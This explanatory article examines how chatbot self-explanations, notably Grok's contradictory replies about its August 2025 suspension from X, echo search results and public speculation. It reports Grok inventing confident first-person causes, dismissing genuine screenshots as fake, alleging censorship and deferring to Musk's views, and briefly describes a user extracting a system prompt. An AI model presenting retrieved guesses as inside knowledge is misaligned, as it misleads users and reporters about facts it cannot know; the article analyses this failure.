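# Chatbot self-explanations that echo news and social-media coverage of the incident

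## What a chatbot can draw on when asked about itself

A self-explanation is a chatbot's answer to a question about why it behaved as it did or what happened to it. Users ask for one when a chatbot has posted something offensive, failed at a task or gone offline, and reporters sometimes quote the reply. Search-enabled chatbots can look up web pages or social-media posts while they compose an answer. They may find users' and reporters' guesses about the incident and repeat them in the first person, as though from memory. An echo is a self-explanation whose content comes from public coverage of the incident, so different coverage would have led to a different answer.

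In a well-known case, X (formerly Twitter) briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 11 August 2025. Gizmodo (2025) reported that Grok gave at least three contradictory answers to users who asked why. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild* (2026), sampled 41,735 public exchanges with Grok on X from the three months after that suspension and used a language model to sort them by purpose. In 6.9% of the exchanges, or close to 2,900, users asked about Grok itself or about AI. Some asked why X had deactivated Grok and whether political bias had played a part.

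### From the question to the answer

Suppose that a user of X writes "@grok why were you suspended?" under somebody else's post. A reply appears soon afterwards. What produced it?

A chatbot's words come from a language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. X describes Grok similarly on its help page. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define the function, to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. xAI's first Grok model, from November 2023, had 314 billion weights.

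The model works from its context, which is all the text it has when it answers, not just the question. The context usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the posts from the thread and then the user's question.

Before answering, the model can call for a search. In this step, called retrieval, ordinary software runs the query and adds the results to the text the model reads. The model then continues predicting tokens from this longer text. According to X's help page, Grok itself determines whether to search public X posts and the web. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different kinds of answers, only one of which draws on a search.

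The prompts that xAI published in May 2025, which Yunzhong Jiangshu (2025) reprinted in *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, split the work of replying on X into two stages. The first stage produced an analysis of the post. The second wrote the reply from the user's query and that analysis, with no separate slot for the original posts. xAI told the model to write no more than 750 characters and to treat the results in the analysis as "a first-pass internet search", not as its own beliefs. xAI has since revised its prompts, so the arrangement in August may have been different.

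A little notation makes the consequence plain. Write C for the context, θ for the weights, and w₁ to wₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is a product of n factors:

P(w₁ … wₙ | C; θ) = P(w₁ | C; θ) × P(w₂ | C, w₁; θ) × … × P(wₙ | C, w₁ … wₙ₋₁; θ)

Apart from the answer's own earlier words, only C and θ appear on the right. If the reply contains a true statement about the suspension, the information came in through the weights or through the context, or else the model hit on the truth by luck. (The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, which is one reason why the same question can yield different answers.)

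### Four possible sources

Text learned in training reaches the answer through the weights. It can supply background on xAI, X's rules, and earlier incidents that people wrote about before the developer collected the data, but not on something that happened a few days ago. Simon Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, called it infuriating how badly chatbots answer questions about themselves, but found it unsurprising because their training data is older than the current version of the product. A day-old suspension is about the hardest case of this problem. The weights do hold the usual reasons platforms suspend accounts, which is enough for a chatbot to give a fluent, plausible answer without any knowledge of the event. Coverage can also enter the weights later. According to X's help page, X may share public posts and users' exchanges with Grok with xAI for training, so speculation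 about an incident may become background knowledge for later models.

The context is a better source, within limits. If the operator has written something relevant into the system prompt, the model can report it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a case from February 2025, when users asked Grok to show how it had arrived at an answer about the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Grok's reply cited an instruction to ignore sources that name Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, then confirmed that an employee had pushed such a change and said the company had reverted it. The reply was informative because the instruction was in the text the model was reading.

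A system prompt covers an incident only if somebody writes the incident into it, and the public ones deal with other things. Willison posted a copy of the Grok 4 chat assistant's prompt on GitHub (simonw, 2025). It covers the apps on which Grok runs, the subscription plans, the tools for reading X posts and the handling of controversial questions. It doesn't mention the status of any account on X. This is decent evidence that the full prompt didn't either, but not proof, because public copies can be incomplete. One reader pointed out that this copy lacked the descriptions of the tools. And in a statement after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, the @grok account blamed several lines, including an instruction that Willison could not find in the history of the published prompts.

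The rest of the context comes from users, and it can contain rumours even before the model searches for anything. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from the spring of 2025 and found that 79.8% of the prompts were replies in existing threads. Someone who asks Grok about its suspension is therefore quite likely to ask under a post about the suspension, which may already offer a theory. The question itself may also suggest a reason that the model did not already have, as in "Were you suspended for what you wrote about Gaza?"

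Of the four sources, only retrieved pages regularly contain news. A chatbot can search them for the company's statement, if there is one, press reports and users' posts, but not for anything unpublished. Grok's searches rely heavily on X. In the conversations that *ShareChat* (2025) gathered, Grok's answers cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia, the next most frequent source, 12,507 times. Most of the Grok conversations cited fewer than five sources. Grok's reply about a recent incident on X may therefore rest on a few posts by people who were guessing.

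Retrieval can supply a chatbot's identity as well as news about it. In July 2025 xAI reported, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that Grok 4 had searched the web when users asked for its surname, because it has none, and had found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The company then instructed the model to distrust third-party sources on questions about its own identity or behaviour, and to rely on its own knowledge instead of searching. This is reasonable for questions about a surname but helps much less with questions about a suspension, because without the search the model has only its weights and the rest of the context, and neither is likely to cover the event. A model that followed the instruction would have to admit ignorance or make something up.

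It can be hard for outsiders to tell which source an answer came from. That same month a user got Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, to print what looked like its system prompt. Willison noted that the text might equally have been a copy of the ordinary Grok 4 prompt that the chatbot had found by searching, and that users could see too little of the product's workings to tell which it was.

The last possible source is the model's access to its own processing, rather than any text. People can sometimes say what they were thinking, and perhaps a model can report some of the computation behind an earlier answer, though how far models can do this is an open research question. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that the explanation comes from a separate computation, run after the answer, which need not involve whatever drove the answer. Even perfect access would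 let the model report only why it had written a certain post, not why X suspended the account, because X's staff or moderation software made that decision.

### What the model normally lacks

X and xAI hold the records that would answer the user's question. X's moderation system should have some record of which rule or report led to the suspension, and whether a person or a program acted on it. Staff at the two companies may also have discussed the case in messages and meetings. Nothing in the published prompts gives the model access to any of this. The prompts also don't include the account's current status, so the model may have no information about the suspension unless the user or a search provides it. xAI could add a two-line notice about the incident to the system prompt, which Grok could then use in its answers.

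The model also has no memory of what it has told other people. xAI's May 2025 prompts gave the chat assistant an optional memory of earlier conversations, but only those with the same user. The template for replies on X had no place for a memory. Mei and colleagues counted a median of 14,213 Grok replies on X per hour in the autumn of 2025, and under this design, each was generated without memory of the others. Two users who ask about the suspension in the same minute trigger separate runs of the model, and neither run has access to the other's answer. An earlier reply can still reach the model if a search returns it as a public post.

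Users do not always allow for this. Mei and colleagues found that many treated Grok as what they call a "Platform Insider", asking it why their own accounts were being censored or whether a politician's post broke X's rules. Grok's first-person replies encourage this, as do its promises. Some replies said Grok would follow a user back, which it cannot do. The wording of a reply that begins "I was suspended because" does not show whether the explanation is based on any record.

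### The app, the account and the model

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) lists three ways to reach Grok: a mobile app, a website, and the @grok account on X. The app and the website offer private conversations, which can run to any length and may draw on the user's earlier chats. The @grok account, which Bobek and colleagues date to 7 March 2025, replies publicly in other people's threads to anyone who tags it. Its replies are often under 450 characters, according to Czopek, which leaves little room to explain where a claim came from. Common Sense Media also found that the account operates under weaker content rules than the app. xAI's code page also distinguishes the two, describing its published prompts as being for "our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". Readers of an article that quotes "Grok" on the suspension may need to check which version the reporter used,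 because the instructions, memory and search may all have differed.

A language model generates @grok's automatic replies, but the model and the account are separate. The account is an entry in X's database with a name, a page and permission to post, while the model is a file of weights that runs on servers. According to Czopek, Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in July 2025, but the account remained @grok. A user who asked @grok the following week why "you" had written the antisemitic posts was therefore asking a different model from the one that wrote them. The account can also post text written by people. Its July statement about the antisemitic posts described how "we" had begun an investigation and run experiments on the instructions, and it reads like the work of xAI's engineers. That gives it a quite different standing from an automatic reply posted by the same account.

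A suspension affects Grok's X account and does not in itself change the model's weights. As far as anyone has reported, the weights were the same before and after the August suspension. While it lasted, visitors to Grok's page found only X's generic notice, which Mediaite's *Grok Rips Elon Musk's Leadership of AI* quotes: "X suspends accounts which violate the X rules." When X restored the account and people asked what had happened, the model had no memory of the suspension and could draw only on its training, its instructions, the thread it was replying to and search results.

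A user who gets a reason for the incident from Grok may then see the same reason in a news story or a dozen posts. If a company's spokesperson and a newspaper gave matching accounts, most people would find that somewhat reassuring, since the spokesperson might have seen the records. Grok's reply is written in the first person, which makes it sound better informed than a spokesperson's, but it may be based on those same posts, so the match may not confirm the reason.

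## Grok's accounts of its suspension in August 2025

Almost every detailed reason the press printed for Grok's suspension on 11 August came from Grok itself. Reporters could see the account go down and come back, but X did not identify an offending post, and xAI added nothing to a remark by Musk. So reporters quoted Grok's replies, which gave conflicting reasons.

### Monday 11 August

Users noticed the suspension on Monday afternoon, when X's "Account suspended" message replaced Grok's page. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended For Accusing Israel* includes a screenshot. The message was X's generic notice, so it doesn't show that anyone at X had decided Grok had broken a rule.

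Greater Kashmir's *Elon Musk’s X suspends Grok, crypto community reacts with memes* (2025) is timestamped 12:57 a.m. Indian time on 12 August, which was 3:27 p.m. on Monday in New York. Grok's page was still down at press time. Allowing for some delay in publication, the suspension probably began around 3 p.m. in New York.

Neither company said how long the suspension lasted. Herbert (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Grok claims it was suspended from X for accusing Israel*, repeats Rolling Stone's figure of roughly 15 minutes. The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Elon’s Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again* gives about 20 minutes, The Deep Dive's *Musk’s AI Chatbot Grok Briefly Suspended From X Platform* gives 15 to 20, and Gizmodo gives less than 30, based on user reports. Ekantipur's Nepali story *X suspended Groke* (2025) also gives 15 to 20 minutes, but took the figure from Grok, which had no better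 way than users to time the outage. The estimates vary about as much as one would expect if people were reloading a page at different moments.

The account came back without its blue verification mark, which reappeared later. According to Business Insider, as cited by The Daily Beast, an explicit video sat at the top of its replies. The account announced its return in a post that The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes: "Zup beaches, I'm back and more based than ever!" ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetically oneself.) The @grok bot normally posts when a user tags it, but this post wasn't a reply to anyone. The Hill reports another unprompted post from that Monday, in which the account boasted about Grok's rank in the App Store and taunted Google. Someone at xAI may well have written both posts. That person could perhaps have found out the cause of the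 suspension, but neither post gives one.

The press widely quoted two of Musk's remarks. He replied to a user who had pointed out the suspension, "Man, we sure shoot ourselves in the foot a lot!" Al-Sibai, in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, places this reply during the outage, while The Daily Beast places it after Grok's return. In response to Grok's claims about Gaza, Musk wrote, "It was just a dumb error. Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." The Hill dates this response to Monday too. NDTV (2025) reports a third post from the same day, saying that "we even do dumb stuff to ourselves". NDTV also says Musk blamed internal misunderstandings at X and xAI, but he does not do so in any of the posts it reproduces.

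Some of Grok's replies were removed. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) quotes one that appealed to "X logs" and reports that it soon disappeared. Herbert reproduces a post in which an account called AIPAC Tracker shares a screenshot of what it describes as a deleted reply. The Deep Dive describes Grok's explanations in general as "later removed", which is too sweeping, since other outlets were able to embed several of them. It is unclear who deleted the missing replies or why.

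### What Grok told different users

*Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (Rizwan, 2025) has the widest selection of Grok's replies, covering three languages. Ekantipur credits Business Insider with the comparison between languages. *xAI's chatbot Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post* (Daily Sabah, 2025) adds a version of Grok's account that attributes the flagging to software. The news agency AFP questioned Grok directly for *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*.

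The table gives the main versions. In the replies, ICJ stands for the International Court of Justice and BJS for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Most outlets did not name the person who asked.

| Reason given | Words of the reply | Language | Recipient | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement about Gaza | "after I stated that Israel and the US are committing genocide in Gaza" | English | A user who asked why | Mediaite |
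| An automated flag on a post about Gaza | "an automated flag on a response citing ICJ reports on Gaza" | English | Not recorded | Daily Sabah |
| Mass reports over Gaza | "came primarily from pro-Israel users and advocacy groups" | English | Not recorded | The New Arab |
| Loosened filters | "This pushed me to respond bluntly on topics like Gaza" | English, as printed | An AFP reporter | *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* |
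| Unspecified posts | "due to inappropriate posts, but xAI has removed them" | English | A user who asked why | Gizmodo; The Daily Beast |
| A platform error | "due to a glitch causing inappropriate posts" | English | Not recorded | Al-Sibai |
| Antisemitic output | "responses seen as antisemitic—echoing the July 2025 incident" | English | Not recorded | NDTV |
| Identifying a person in pornography | "identifying an individual in adult content" | English | Not recorded | Herbert, from Rolling Stone |
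| Homicide statistics | "quoting FBI/BJS stats on homicide rates by race" | French, in X's translation | Not recorded | Rizwan |
| Bugs or mass reports | "bugs or mass reports" | Portuguese, in translation | Not recorded | Rizwan |
| No suspension at all | "I'm fully operational and unsuspended on X" | English | A user who asked if it was true | Gizmodo; The Daily Beast |
| No suspension; an old or fake screenshot | "I'm back and was never suspended. The screenshot is fake" | English | Not recorded | NDTV |

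Some of these explanations are compatible. Users might have reported a post about Gaza in large numbers, X's software might have flagged it as hateful, and X might have suspended the account and then decided that the flag was a mistake. That would account for four or five rows, but not for the homicide statistics or the woman in the video. X could have acted on several posts at once, but each of these replies cited one offence as the reason and did not mention the others.

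The denials contradict everything else in the table. The one NDTV recorded also contradicts itself, because Grok can't be "back" from a suspension that never happened. The plainer denial is slightly less absurd than it looks, because Grok's account was indeed "unsuspended" when the reply went out. Al-Sibai quotes a version in which Grok argues that it couldn't be replying if X had suspended the account. That shows the account was active when Grok posted, but not that it had been active during the half hour before. In other replies, Grok called users' screenshots of the suspended page "fabricated".

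Several replies were more tentative than press coverage suggested. The reply about antisemitic responses also included the caveat "Official details are unclear", which appears in NDTV's full copy, but Rizwan and The Deep Dive both quote the reason without it. Another reply attributed the flagging to mass reports but qualified this with "likely", and the Portuguese reply gave two alternative explanations.

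The table also can't show how common each version was, because reporters naturally picked odd replies and quoted a few dozen at most. The account typically posted more than 14,000 replies an hour that autumn, according to Mei and colleagues.

The differences between languages may not mean much either. Ekantipur reports that Grok's answer varied by country, but the evidence is one reply in French and one in Portuguese, and the English replies differ from one another just as much.

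### Posts, screenshots and quotations

An embedded post loads from X, so it is better evidence than a screenshot. Gizmodo embedded the reply about "inappropriate posts" and the plain denial. For the reply about accusing Israel and the US of genocide, it had only screenshots, including one shared by the user Yashar Ali, and said it could not verify them. Mediaite printed the same reply almost word for word without saying how it got the text. It may have seen the post itself or only the same screenshot, so its report is weak confirmation.

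That screenshot isn't the only evidence that Grok gave the Gaza explanation. NDTV and Rizwan both embedded a @grok post of 11 August attributing the suspension to content flagged under the hateful conduct rules, including citations of ICJ and UN reports on "plausible genocide in Gaza". This account is milder than the one in the screenshot, in which Grok had made the accusation itself rather than citing the findings of a court and the UN. NDTV also embedded the reply about antisemitic responses and the denial in which Grok blamed a July glitch.

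Readers have to trust the reporters for the remaining versions. Rizwan quotes the French reply only in X's translation, and Herbert got the reply about adult content from Rolling Stone. There is no particular reason to think that anyone invented these replies, but readers can't check the wording or see what the user had asked.

The image that Grok dismissed as fake is better supported than most of Grok's replies. Mediaite and Greater Kashmir described the suspended page in their breaking reports, and Musk's "dumb error" remark implies that the suspension happened. Ekantipur mentions an earlier suspension in July, so old screenshots may have existed, but that would not make Monday's suspension a rumour.

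### What Grok told AFP

AFP published its story on Tuesday 12 August. Grok told the agency's reporter that a July update had "loosened my filters" to make it more engaging and less "politically correct". Grok said this had led it to answer bluntly on subjects such as Gaza, that the answers had triggered hate speech flags, and that xAI had since adjusted its settings.

Grok also said, "Musk and xAI are censoring me." In another answer, it said the company was "constantly fiddling with my settings" to keep it under control on contentious topics. According to Grok, the aim was to avoid controversies that might drive away advertisers or break X's rules. AFP does not say whether the reporter questioned the @grok account or the app.

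Part of this is true as background. In its July apology, which Rizwan quotes, xAI traced that month's antisemitic posts to an update in code upstream of the bot, and the company does revise Grok's instructions. But xAI has published nothing that connects the update to Gaza or to the suspension. The claims about advertisers concern executives' private reasoning, which Grok had no evident way of knowing. The previous day's embedded post about Gaza also had a different tone. Its visible text breaks off after "Elon isn't directly controlling", which at least sounds like a defence of Musk.

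News outlets repeated the accusation. The Taipei Times (2025) ran the AFP story on 14 August with "censoring me" in its first sentence. South China Morning Post's *Musk’s Grok AI suspended from X after Gaza ‘genocide’ claims* stated as fact in its standfirst that the filters had been loosened.

### The actual cause

When The Daily Beast asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to Musk's "dumb error" post, which is the closest thing to an official explanation. AFP got no answer from X and reported that there was no official explanation. X did not immediately respond to Gizmodo or The Hill either.

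Musk, who called the suspension a "dumb error", was much better placed than Grok to know the cause, because he owned both companies and could have asked the people responsible. He also had an obvious interest in making light of the affair. Taken at face value, his remark rules out a considered decision that Grok deserved suspension, but it leaves open whether software misclassified a post about Gaza, an employee pressed the wrong button, or something else went wrong. Musk's other claim, that Grok didn't know the reason, is easier to accept because it fits what the published prompts show about the information Grok receives.

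Al-Sibai could not find the original post about Gaza, though it may have been among the deleted posts. The New Arab notes that Grok had accused Israel of genocide as early as March, and Herbert found it still doing so after the suspension. If one such statement were enough for a suspension, X could have suspended the account at any time in the previous five months. A wave of complaints might explain the timing, since groups of users have sometimes abused X's enforcement systems to force a suspension, but the only evidence of a wave here comes from Grok's replies.

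Daily Sabah reports that after Grok's return, its position changed to war crimes being likely and genocide unproven. The change is weak evidence that xAI had adjusted something because of Gaza, since The New Arab found both the old and new positions among the later replies, and differently worded questions or chance could produce the same mixture.

The timing of the suspension fits the adult-content explanation but is weak evidence for it. Mediaite and Rolling Stone both report that Grok's last reply before the suspension was to a user who had posted a pornographic video, and Rolling Stone adds that the user wanted the name of a woman in it. The rate that Mei and colleagues measured comes to about four replies a second. If that Monday was similar, Grok sent some forty replies in the last ten seconds, and the one that reporters noticed is not especially likely to be the cause. Harikrishnan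 (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Faces Brief Suspension Amid Controversial Responses*, also reports that Grok told the user it could not identify the woman. Harikrishnan cites no source for this, but if it is right, Grok later admitted to something it had not done in that reply.

Grok's quoted replies left out other possible causes of the suspension. The Deep Dive cites screenshots of a deleted Sunday post in which Grok called Donald Trump the most notorious criminal in Washington. Al-Sibai recalls that in the days before the suspension Grok had been labelling harmless pictures, including one of a cloudy sky, as antisemitic dog whistles. Either could have drawn complaints, but no one has linked either to the suspension. X and xAI appear to have published nothing further about the cause.

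## How search results become a first-person account

Grok gave about a dozen accounts of a suspension it had no records of. Nobody has published the searches behind those replies, so any explanation is partly inference, though there is good evidence to draw on. A month earlier, users had recorded Grok 4's searches on other questions about itself, and xAI confirmed one case in which a search supplied the answer.

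### Writing the query

The model writes its own search queries token by token, like all its text. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a GitHub copy of the chat assistant's prompt, lists the search tools. One searches the web and returns ten results by default. Others search X by keyword, meaning or user, or fetch a whole thread.

"Why were you suspended?" would be a useless search query because "you" could refer to anyone, so the model has to replace "you" with a name. It might search for "Grok suspended", which mostly finds other people's posts, or restrict the search to posts from @grok, which finds the account's own earlier replies.

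The model's choice of search query can determine its answer. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning included a statement that Grok has no personal opinions. The model then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for Musk's posts, collected 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the model looked for Grok's own posts on the subject, found no recent ones, and searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". The results included Al Jazeera, NPR and CNN, and the model answered "Palestine".

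The system prompt, as Grok printed it for Willison, didn't tell the model to consult Musk or news about itself. Willison's best guess was that the model connected the question with xAI and its owner, Musk. The model had no opinion to give, so it searched for reports of one. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that questions about abortion and immigration set off similar searches, while a question about the best type of mango did not.

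### An hour of guesses

A search can only rank what people have already written. A data void is a subject with so little reliable text that the earliest posts dominate the results. When an account is suspended, for example, users who see the page can post about it within minutes, but the page doesn't show the reason, so they guess. People who could check the records take longer to comment, if they do at all. Even Musk's "dumb error" post on 11 August didn't specify the cause.

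Ranking probably makes this worse. In the July 2025 prompt, a keyword search of X returned ten posts in "Top" order unless the model specified the latest ones. "Top" broadly favours posts that have drawn a lot of attention. Readers can't check the guesses either, so a post may do well because it is funny or confirms what people already suspected. *grok* (2026), a third-party collection of Grok's prompts, has a version from February 2026 in which a search returns only three posts by default, so one popular joke could be a third of the evidence.

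### Choosing between conflicting posts

Conflicting search results are common even on older subjects. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an estimate that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. It also describes a well-known failure from May 2024, when Google's search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke in a forum thread, which the model repeated even though its training gave it ample reason to reject it. If a chatbot was suspended an hour ago, its weights contain no specific information about the suspension that could counter a joke in the search results.

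A chatbot doesn't have a separate step for weighing witnesses unless its developer builds one. Every retrieved sentence simply shifts the probabilities of the next token. Researchers have tried to add such a step, and one of their designs shows why a data void is hard even for a careful system. *ConflictRAG* (2026) has a language model score each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. Write xᵢⱼ for the score of document i on criterion j, and m for the number of documents. The weight wⱼ of each criterion then follows from how much the documents differ on it:

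pᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ / Σᵢ xᵢⱼ

Eⱼ = −(1 / ln m) × Σᵢ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ

wⱼ = (1 − Eⱼ) / Σₖ (1 − Eₖ)

If all the documents score the same on a criterion, Eⱼ equals 1 and the criterion gets no weight. This is sensible when comparing a court record with a blog post, because they differ in authority. But three posts about the suspension, all written by anonymous users in the same hour, would score the same on authority and recency. If they were also equally relevant and agreed with one another equally little, specificity would get all the weight, and the most detailed guess would rank highest. A user who named a particular post about Gaza would rank above one who wrote "no idea, probably a glitch". *ConflictRAG* acknowledges that the consistency criterion can favour a wrong majority, and in the tests that criterion added only 2.1% to accuracy. There is no sign that xAI uses this method, but a cruder one is unlikely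 to do better on the same three posts.

Another family of methods, contrastive decoding, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the retrieved text, then pushes the answer further in the direction the text moved it. A version called AdaCAD pushes harder the more the two sets of probabilities differ. *Don't Pick a Winner* tested this and found that the size of the difference doesn't indicate whether the model or the retrieved text is wrong. As a result, the push was strongest exactly when the retrieved text was false.

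Developers can also tell a model how far to trust the documents it retrieves. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tests models under a strict policy, which makes the documents the primary source of truth even if they look mistaken, and a soft one, which lets the model prefer its own knowledge where the documents contradict well-known facts. The soft policy would have caught the glue error, but it doesn't help with a suspension, about which there are no well-known facts yet. *ConflictScore* (2026) shows a model the claim in its answer that conflicts with the documents and asks it to reconsider, weighing the quality and credibility of each source rather than following the majority. That is good advice, but a model with only a handful of anonymous posts to go on should conclude that nobody knows.

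### From "users say" to "I"

Suppose the search returns the sentence "Users say Grok was suspended for its posts about Gaza." The model changes "Grok" to "I" because the system prompt identifies it as Grok and the user has asked about "you". The result, "Users say I was suspended for my posts about Gaza", is as accurate as the original.

The harm comes from dropping the attribution "users say". A person who states the reason for their own suspension has normally received an email about it, or at least spoken to someone, so without the attribution a reader will assume that Grok has a similar source.

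Attribution can be lost at several points. According to *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025*, another language model first summarised any web page the chat assistant opened. In the two-stage process on X, the second stage had no access to sources that the first stage's analysis left out, and it had little room to name any source. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* also reprints the prompt for DeepSearch, a research mode in the app, in which xAI asked for links to sources but told the model not to mention failed attempts or the use of tools. A reader would therefore not learn that a search for an official statement had found nothing.

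xAI's May instructions for @grok told the model that search results were not its beliefs and that it should express uncertainty when unsure. The second instruction may be why some of the August replies included the word "likely". But a model can present a claim as uncertain without saying where it came from, and "I was likely suspended for posts about Gaza" still sounds like a cautious statement from someone with inside knowledge.

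### An invented example

The following case is invented. A chatbot called Lark has an account on a social network. The network suspends it from 2:00 to 2:05 one afternoon and gives no reason. Three users then post theories:

- At 2:10, in English, with 5,000 likes: "Lark got suspended for insulting the mayor."
- At 2:30, in English, with 40 likes: "Lark was suspended because trolls mass-reported it."
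- At 2:45, in Spanish, with 900 likes: a post blaming a technical fault.

None of the people posting about the suspension of Lark, a chatbot, has seen any records. Lark's search returns posts that match the words of its query, most popular first. People ask Lark two questions, "Why were you suspended?" and "Did mass reports get you suspended?"

| What varies | Question and time | Posts found | Lark's reply |
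|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "Why were you suspended?", 3:00 | Mayor, then mass reports | "I was suspended for insulting the mayor." |
| Wording | "Did mass reports get you suspended?", 3:00 | Mass reports | "Yes, trolls mass-reported me." |
| Language | "Why were you suspended?" in Spanish, 3:00 | Technical fault | "It was a technical fault," in Spanish |
| Timing | "Why were you suspended?", 2:06 | None | "I haven't been suspended." |
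| Random sampling | "Why were you suspended?", 3:00 again | Mayor, then mass reports | "I was suspended after mass reports." |

Lark has given four reasons or denials in an hour, and its weights and instructions were the same throughout. In symbols, let q be the question, t the time, D a set of retrieved posts and a an answer. Then

P(a | q, t) = Σ P(D | q, t) × P(a | q, D; θ)

where the sum runs over every set of posts that the search might return. Timing and language act mainly through the first factor. Wording acts through both, since a leading question changes the query and also makes "yes" a likelier first word. Sampling affects both too, because the model samples the words of the query as well as those of the answer.

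Chance alone can explain the last row. Suppose that, with the same two posts in its context, Lark blames the mayor's insult with probability 0.6, blames mass reports with probability 0.3, and says it doesn't know with probability 0.1. Two people who ask the same question at the same moment will get the same answer with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and different answers with probability 0.54.

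Real cases show most of these effects. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok 4 ran five searches and gave a long answer with a table, despite his request for one word. xAI's July 2025 inquiry, which Willison quotes, also found that instructions to match a post's tone and context had led @grok to reinforce leanings already present in the thread.

### Grok on breaking news

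The best large-scale test of @grok on a new event is *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The lab collected @grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, when the account published about 450,000 posts in total. Using GPT-4.1, the lab classified nearly 130,000 of the collected posts as being about the war.

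One AI-generated video, which claimed to show a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv, had over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies, so the lab could compare hundreds of answers about the same post. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. In some replies, it blamed a Houthi missile attack of 4 May, which was real but unrelated to the video. In others, it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, sometimes based on captions that the video didn't contain.

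Then X attached a community note, a correction written by users, to the video. Before the note, 31% of the replies had confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The earliest sign of the note is a screenshot from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times in replies that called the video inauthentic, though a few replies still called it real. This is about as close to a controlled experiment as public data allow, because the video and presumably the model stayed the same, while new text available to the model changed its answers within a minute or so.

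The lab also recorded errors based on accurate sources. Grok called another fake video real on the basis of reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN about the strikes. Those reports showed that buildings in Tel Aviv had been hit, not that the video was genuine. A chatbot could make the same mistake about itself. It might find accurate reports that Grok had made statements about Gaza and that X had suspended it, then claim without further evidence that the statements caused the suspension.

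Grok was sometimes consistent. When asked about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent, it replied more than 170 times that it could not verify the claim, even when given a post that over four million people had seen. DFRLab also mapped the language of Grok's posts and found that the Arabic ones were clearly separate from those in English and Spanish. This is weaker evidence that Grok told Arabic readers something different, because the separation may partly reflect differences between the languages themselves.

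Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how chatbots' answers changed after it published a fact check. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publication and again afterwards. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected themselves once the fact check was online. Other corrections were less reliable. For example, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but claimed in the same revision that he was not the mayor.

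Some answers might have changed by chance when the question was asked again, so the corrections that cited Full Fact's article are more convincing. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface instead of the ordinary app, and that the prompts linked to social-media posts instead of supplying the images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. Both objections bear on how often ordinary users see such errors, but matter less to the finding that a new web page can change the answer.

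Chatbots do much better when the press has already settled a question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models 150 questions a day for 14 days about emerging news in six regions. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct. Gemini 3 Flash got about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in 7. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) allowed models up to five searches and five page visits per question, but did not control how much the commercial search services searched. Accuracy ranged from 11.0% to 90.0%. GPT-5.2's search service scored highest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scored 40.0%.

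All of these models have successors, and the newer ones are probably better at finding the right page. But such benchmarks include only questions with known answers, and the reason for Grok's suspension wasn't known. High scores on news questions may lead people to trust the chatbot too much on other questions. Contested posts are a fairer comparison. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok-3's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so most of the difficulty lay in the posts.

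### The surname

The clearest known example of a chatbot turning search results into a statement about itself came from Grok 4 in July 2025. A few days earlier, @grok had called itself "MechaHitler" during a run of antisemitic posts, and the name had become a meme. When users then asked Grok 4 Heavy to return its surname and no other text, it answered "Hitler". TechIssuesToday (2025) reported on 13 July that users had replicated this repeatedly. Some of them suspected that the model had picked up the name from posts and jokes about the incident.

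xAI confirmed in its 15 July statement, which Willison reproduces, that when Grok is asked for its surname, it "doesn't have one so it searches the internet". The web had a great deal of text about "MechaHitler" but nothing serious about Grok's surname, which made the question an unusually pure data void. The model took the only candidate it found and presented it as its own name. Because the prompt demanded a single word, Grok also could not add that "some people on X call me that".

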